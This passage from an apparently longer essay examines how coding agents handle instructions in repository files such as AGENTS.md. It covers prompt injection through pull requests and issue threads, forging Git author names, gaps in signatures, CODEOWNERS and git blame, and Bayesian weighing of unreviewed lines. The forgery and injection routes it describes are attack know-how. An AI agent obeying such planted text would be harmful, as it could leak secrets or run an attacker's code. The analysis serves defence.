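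Some difference is unavoidable because there is nobody to ask in an unattended run, but Codex removed the question without adding an equally strong protection. GitHub's rule for forks doesn't depend on a question, since a run without secrets can't leak them whatever the code does. Waizman similarly recommends that Codex have no access to credential folders when it runs unattended, and notes that ordinary development tasks don't require such access.

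Waizman also advises never using the unattended mode on a repository the user didn't write. That is sensible on a laptop that stores passwords, but stricter than necessary on a disposable server with nothing to steal. If maintainers followed this advice everywhere, they couldn't use an agent to test outside contributions.

### What confinement can't do for text

GitHub's guidance on `pull_request_target` allows a privileged workflow to fetch a stranger's code if the workflow only inspects the code as data and never runs it. That works for a program that counts changed lines, because nothing in the code can change how the program counts. But a language model might follow an instruction written in the code, so even inspecting it is risky for an agent. A maintainer could follow GitHub's guidance exactly and still let a stranger influence an agent that has access to the project's secrets.

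One response is to restrict the agent's tools. The maintainers of TinyUSB, a library for USB devices, let people call Claude on pull requests from forks in a job that holds a secret and a token that can make changes. They gave Claude no general command-line tool because build commands could run an attacker's code, according to a comment in Pigweed's copy of the workflow. This keeps the attacker's code from running, but the attacker's text can still influence what Claude writes.

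When the tests finish, the server can delete the sandbox and any changes the code made there. A sandbox can also contain an agent's commands, but the stranger's text stays in the session record and can affect the agent's report, next edit and answer to the user. If the agent has read line F, deleting the sandbox won't remove the suggestion to install a package. Starting a new session would remove it, but the agent would also lose what it had learned about the bug.

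GitHub's Agentic Workflows keep secrets away from the agent and hold every change it proposes for vetting, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that these protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly. Automated vetting can find a password in a comment, but it would have more trouble recognising a misleading summary of a pull request, because the summary may look normal.

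A stronger approach is to split the work between two agents and restrict what passes between them. One agent, with no secrets and no power to change anything, could read the date library's issue thread and return only a date, a place and the time the library should have given. A program would check that each value is valid, so a request to install something could not be passed on as a date. The second agent would fix the bug from those values without reading the thread.

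This limits what a stranger can do, but the report can still be wrong, because the first agent could return the wrong date. The two agents also need separate folders, since instructions left in AGENTS.md would bypass the check, as in Novee's attack on Codex. Some bugs are too complicated to describe in three values. Someone has to read the thread for those bugs, and a maintainer who reads it can write the description for the agent.

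## What commit history, signatures and code ownership prove

GitHub can rank a comment by its author's standing because the author had to log in to write it. An agent on a user's laptop often has only the clone, which offers weaker evidence of who wrote what. Git stores names and dates with each commit, and sometimes a signature. A project may also list the people responsible for particular files.

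### The author's name

Git doesn't verify a commit author's identity. It takes the author's name and email address from settings on the committer's computer, and a documented option lets the committer enter any others instead. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, calls the author field "free text the committer typed".

GitHub can make a false name look real because it links a commit to whichever account has the matching email address. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, explain how an attacker can copy a developer's address from a public project's history, put it in their own Git settings, and push a commit that GitHub displays with the victim's profile. The commit doesn't appear on the victim's activity page, so the victim may never find out. In 2021, somebody used the names of real developers to push malicious commits to php-src,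 the source code of the PHP language.

A false author name on a commit isn't enough to get a line into a project, because someone with the right to change the base branch still has to add the line. False names are more useful in a lookalike copy of a project, whose owner can fill the history with commits under the real maintainers' names.

Forging the user's own name could be even more effective. If an agent treated every line committed under the user's name as the user's instruction, a stranger who knew the user's email address could give it orders.

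### Signatures and the "Verified" badge

A developer can sign a commit with a *private key*, a secret that only they should have. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this commit. The signature doesn't show who the holder is, so somebody has to link the key to a person.

The link between a signing key and the named author is often missing. Mockus drew 398 apparently personal keys at random and found the public half of only 78 on a public key server. Of those, 39 carried an email address that matched the author named in the commits. People may also share keys. Mockus found 32,192 keys that signed commits for two author names which existing records treated as different people. In 72% of these cases, the names and addresses had nothing in common. Mockus takes this to mean that two people used one key, but one person using a pseudonym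 would look the same.

Developers link a signing key to their GitHub account by adding the public key to it. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that the site marks a commit "Verified" if its signature is valid. The badge stays even if the owner later revokes the key. This keeps a project's history stable, but a commit signed with a stolen key would also keep its badge after the owner discovered the theft.

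An unsigned commit normally gets no badge. Developers can turn on vigilant mode, which marks unsigned commits in their name as "Unverified", but it is off by default. A forged commit therefore usually looks like any other unsigned commit.

### What merging on the website changes

Maintainers often merge a pull request by pressing a button on the hosting site, and this can change who signed the commits.

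A *squash* merge combines all the contributor's commits into a new one. GitHub signs commits made through its website with its own key, so the new commit is "Verified" even if the contributor never signed anything. Any signatures the contributor did make aren't on it. The "Rebase and merge" button recreates the contributor's commits one at a time on the base branch. GitHub doesn't have the contributor's private key and doesn't sign these commits with its own, so the new commits are unsigned even if the originals were signed.

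The badge on a line from a squash merge therefore shows that GitHub made the commit for someone logged in to an account with the right to merge, but it doesn't identify who wrote the line.

Signatures from the hosting site make signing look more common than it is. Mockus examined 5.87 billion commits from public repositories and found that 17.59% were signed. Of the 62.6 million authors, 50.3% appeared only on commits signed with a shared key, such as a hosting site's, and 49.0% appeared on no signed commits. Only 0.74% had a personal key. One GitHub key had signed commits under more than 30 million author names.

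Sharma and Kancherla found that about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories over five years had verified signatures, excluding commits made by bots or through GitHub's website. The share was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine learning projects. An agent that ignored unsigned instructions would therefore ignore most legitimate ones.

### Code owners

A project can have a file named CODEOWNERS that assigns people or teams to particular files. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the site asks the owners of a file to review any pull request that changes it. Their approval is required only if an administrator turns on "Require review from Code Owners". That setting is stored on GitHub, so an agent can't tell from the clone whether anyone had to approve a change to AGENTS.md.

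Where GitHub enforces the rule, one owner's approval is enough. If several patterns in CODEOWNERS match a path, only the last one counts. For example, a project might assign AGENTS.md to its lead maintainer and then, further down, assign every Markdown file to a documentation team. The documentation team could then approve new instructions to agents without the lead maintainer. GitHub also advises projects to assign an owner to CODEOWNERS itself, because otherwise someone could first change the owners and then the file they protect.

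A pull request can't replace the owners who will review it, because GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch. But a fork inherits the file from the original project. GitHub recognises the people it names as owners in the fork only if the fork's owner has given them write access, so they usually can't approve anything there. A user who clones a fork may therefore see respected maintainers listed as owners of an AGENTS.md that those maintainers have never reviewed.

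### Line-by-line history

Git's `blame` command shows who last changed each line of a file and in which commit. That person may not have written the line. If someone reformats a whole file with a program, their name appears beside every line the program altered.

Since version 2.23, `git blame` has been able to skip listed commits, as *Exclude linting & formatting commits when running Git blame* (2020) explains. When it skips a commit, it names whoever edited the line before. The 3D graphics project Blender keeps such a list, *git-blame-ignore-revs*, for commits that change only things like layout and spelling. Skipping these commits is usually more informative, but an attacker who got a hostile commit onto the list could make an earlier, innocent author appear responsible. An agent that uses a project's list should check what the skipped commits changed.

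A whole paragraph in a Markdown instruction file is often a single line, so `git blame` lists a person who corrects one spelling mistake as the author of all the instructions in that paragraph. If somebody deletes "not" from "do not upload logs", `git blame` shows their name but not the earlier wording. The agent has to look at earlier versions to find the commit that gave the line its present meaning.

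Text that moved from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md can mislead in the same way, unless the agent tells Git to search for copied lines.

### Marks left by AI tools

A line crediting an AI tool suggests that a model may have written a rule, but tools and their users add these lines inconsistently. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its credit with any text and Cursor lets them turn it off. In VS Code, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 40% of projects with traces of coding agents had no such traces in their commits.

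The number of agent commits a researcher finds therefore depends on how they search. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a late-2025 snapshot of public repositories. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Codex appeared in 814,522 pull requests in another dataset but left only 843 recognisable commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this gap to squash merges that erased the credit.

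Researchers have also tried to recognise unmarked agent commits from their content. Horikawa and colleagues removed the marks from agents' commits and trained several detectors to tell them from human ones. The best detector scored a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so most of those it flagged were labelled human. At the reported rates, it would flag about 88 of every 1,000 commits, about 59 of them labelled human. Some of those 59 may be agents' work, since the study labelled any commit without a recognised mark as human.

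The detector relied mostly on the length of commit messages. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one in the same repository. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code commits only with human commits of similar size, the detector's score fell from 86% to 60%, and guessing would score 50%. An agent therefore can't reliably tell whether a person wrote a line in AGENTS.md. Checking the line against the code is usually better.

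### Signing the instruction file itself

A maintainer could avoid some of these problems by signing the finished text of AGENTS.md and publishing the signature beside it. The harness could then check it in any clone, and a squash merge wouldn't remove it, because the signature would cover the file and not the contributor's commits.

Developers would still have to manage keys, and many don't. Sigstore, a software-signing project, removes most of that work. Mockus explains that its gitsign tool uses a short-lived certificate tied to an account the developer has logged in to. The developer has no long-lived key to lose, and the certificate names an account that others can recognise. Sigstore signatures and others based on the same kind of certificate made up only 0.02% of the signed commits that Mockus counted.

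A signature on an instruction file should also cover the project's name. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a well-known project's AGENTS.md, with its valid signature, into a repository where its commands run different scripts. The signature should preferably cover a version number too, so that nobody can bring back an old file with a rule the maintainers have since removed. Like the hash described earlier, it would also have to cover any scripts the file refers to.

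The same method could work for skills and plugins. A signature on an update to Stripe's agent plugin, for example, could show that the update came from Stripe, but not that the user wanted the agent to follow it.

### Checking one instruction

An agent can combine these records to assess a single line. It shouldn't do this for every line, because a long file may have dozens and most are harmless. It should first look at what the line asks for, and check the records only if they could change what it does.

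1. **What does the line ask for?** The agent can follow a formatting rule without further checks, and it needs the user's agreement to spend money whoever wrote the line. The records matter most for lines in between, such as an instruction to run an unfamiliar setup script.
2. **Who wrote it?** The agent should trace the line back past any reformatting or move to the commit that gave it its present meaning. The author's name is only a claim unless a personal signature supports it.
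3. **Who approved it?** A clone doesn't contain reviews, so the agent has to look up the pull request on the hosting site. It should check whether someone other than the author approved the final version of the change. If it has no network access, it should treat the review as unknown, not as missing.
4. **Is it on the base branch?** The agent should compare the file with the current version in the original project. A line that exists only in a fork has at most the fork owner's approval, and a line that exists only in a pull request may have nobody's.
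5. **Has it changed since the user last worked there?** Git keeps a local log in each clone of when commits were made there and when updates arrived. A clone doesn't copy this log from the project, so a stranger can't alter it by forging a name in a commit. In a fresh clone, every line is new to the user.

If the folder came as a downloaded archive that includes Git's own settings, running Git there to read the history could start another program, as in the attack on Claude Code's start-up. It is safer for the agent to look up the history on the hosting site or make a fresh clone.

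### Weighing a missing review

Suppose the date library's AGENTS.md contains an instruction to run a setup script before the tests, and the agent finds that nobody reviewed the change that added it. How suspicious should the agent be?

The answer depends on how common hostile changes are and how often honest ones go without review. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1 change in 1,000 is hostile, and that review is missing for 60% of hostile changes and 5% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unreviewed change is hostile is

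(0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.0006 / 0.05055 ≈ 1.2%.

Finding that nobody reviewed a change makes it about 12 times as likely to be hostile, but nearly 99% of unreviewed changes are still honest. If somebody did review the change, the probability that it is hostile falls to about 0.04%.

This difference can change what the agent should do. With the values assumed earlier for the build log, asking is better than silently following the line unless the user is more than 99.6% likely to approve. If the user would approve of every honest setup script, the chance of approval is 98.8% without review and 99.96% with it. So the agent should ask about the unreviewed script, or run it in a sandbox, but can run the reviewed one and mention it in its report.

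An instruction to upload the build log is itself evidence of an attack, because attackers want data more often than maintainers do. Suppose that 20% of hostile changes and 0.2% of honest ones, reviewed or not, contain an instruction to upload something. An unreviewed upload instruction then has about a 55% chance of being hostile, and a reviewed one about a 4% chance. The agent should ask the user in both cases, so looking up the review helps little here.

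The probability depends heavily on the 5% figure, which varies between projects. In a project with only one maintainer, none of that person's changes have a second reviewer. A missing review is then equally common among honest and hostile changes made from the maintainer's account, so the probability stays at 0.1%. The agent should check how the project usually handles reviews before treating a missing one as a warning.

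If 90% of honest changes and all hostile ones are unsigned, a missing signature raises the probability that a change is hostile only from 0.1% to 0.11%. But if a maintainer signs 99% of their commits, an unsigned commit under their name has about a 9% chance of being hostile.

The agent also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. A new contributor's commits are likely to be unsigned, so treating the unfamiliar author and the missing signature as independent warning signs would make ordinary newcomers look dangerous.

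### When the records are correct but the line is still wrong

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, or steals an access token as in the Amazon Q case, can produce a commit history that looks normal. If they edit AGENTS.md on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit and marks it "Verified". Requiring a second person to review changes helps, because the attacker would also need to deceive that person or take over their account.

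GitHub also records who approved a change but not whether they read it. The 60% figure above allows for careless approval, since it is based on the assumption that 40% of hostile changes pass review.

Genuine maintainers also write lines for their own purposes, such as the jqwik message or a preference for short answers, and a correct record of who wrote them doesn't make them the user's instructions.

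Line B, the "Powered by" credit, passes most of these checks because a maintainer merged it and it is on the base branch. Those facts alone don't give the agent a reason to add the credit to the user's other projects.

The records come closest to showing that the user adopted a line when the user made the commit. If the local log confirms this, the agent has good evidence that the user at least saved the line, but they may not have read it, as can happen with blocks that some development tools insert. This is enough for the agent to follow a harmless line, but it should still show the user a line that tells it to send data somewhere before acting on it.
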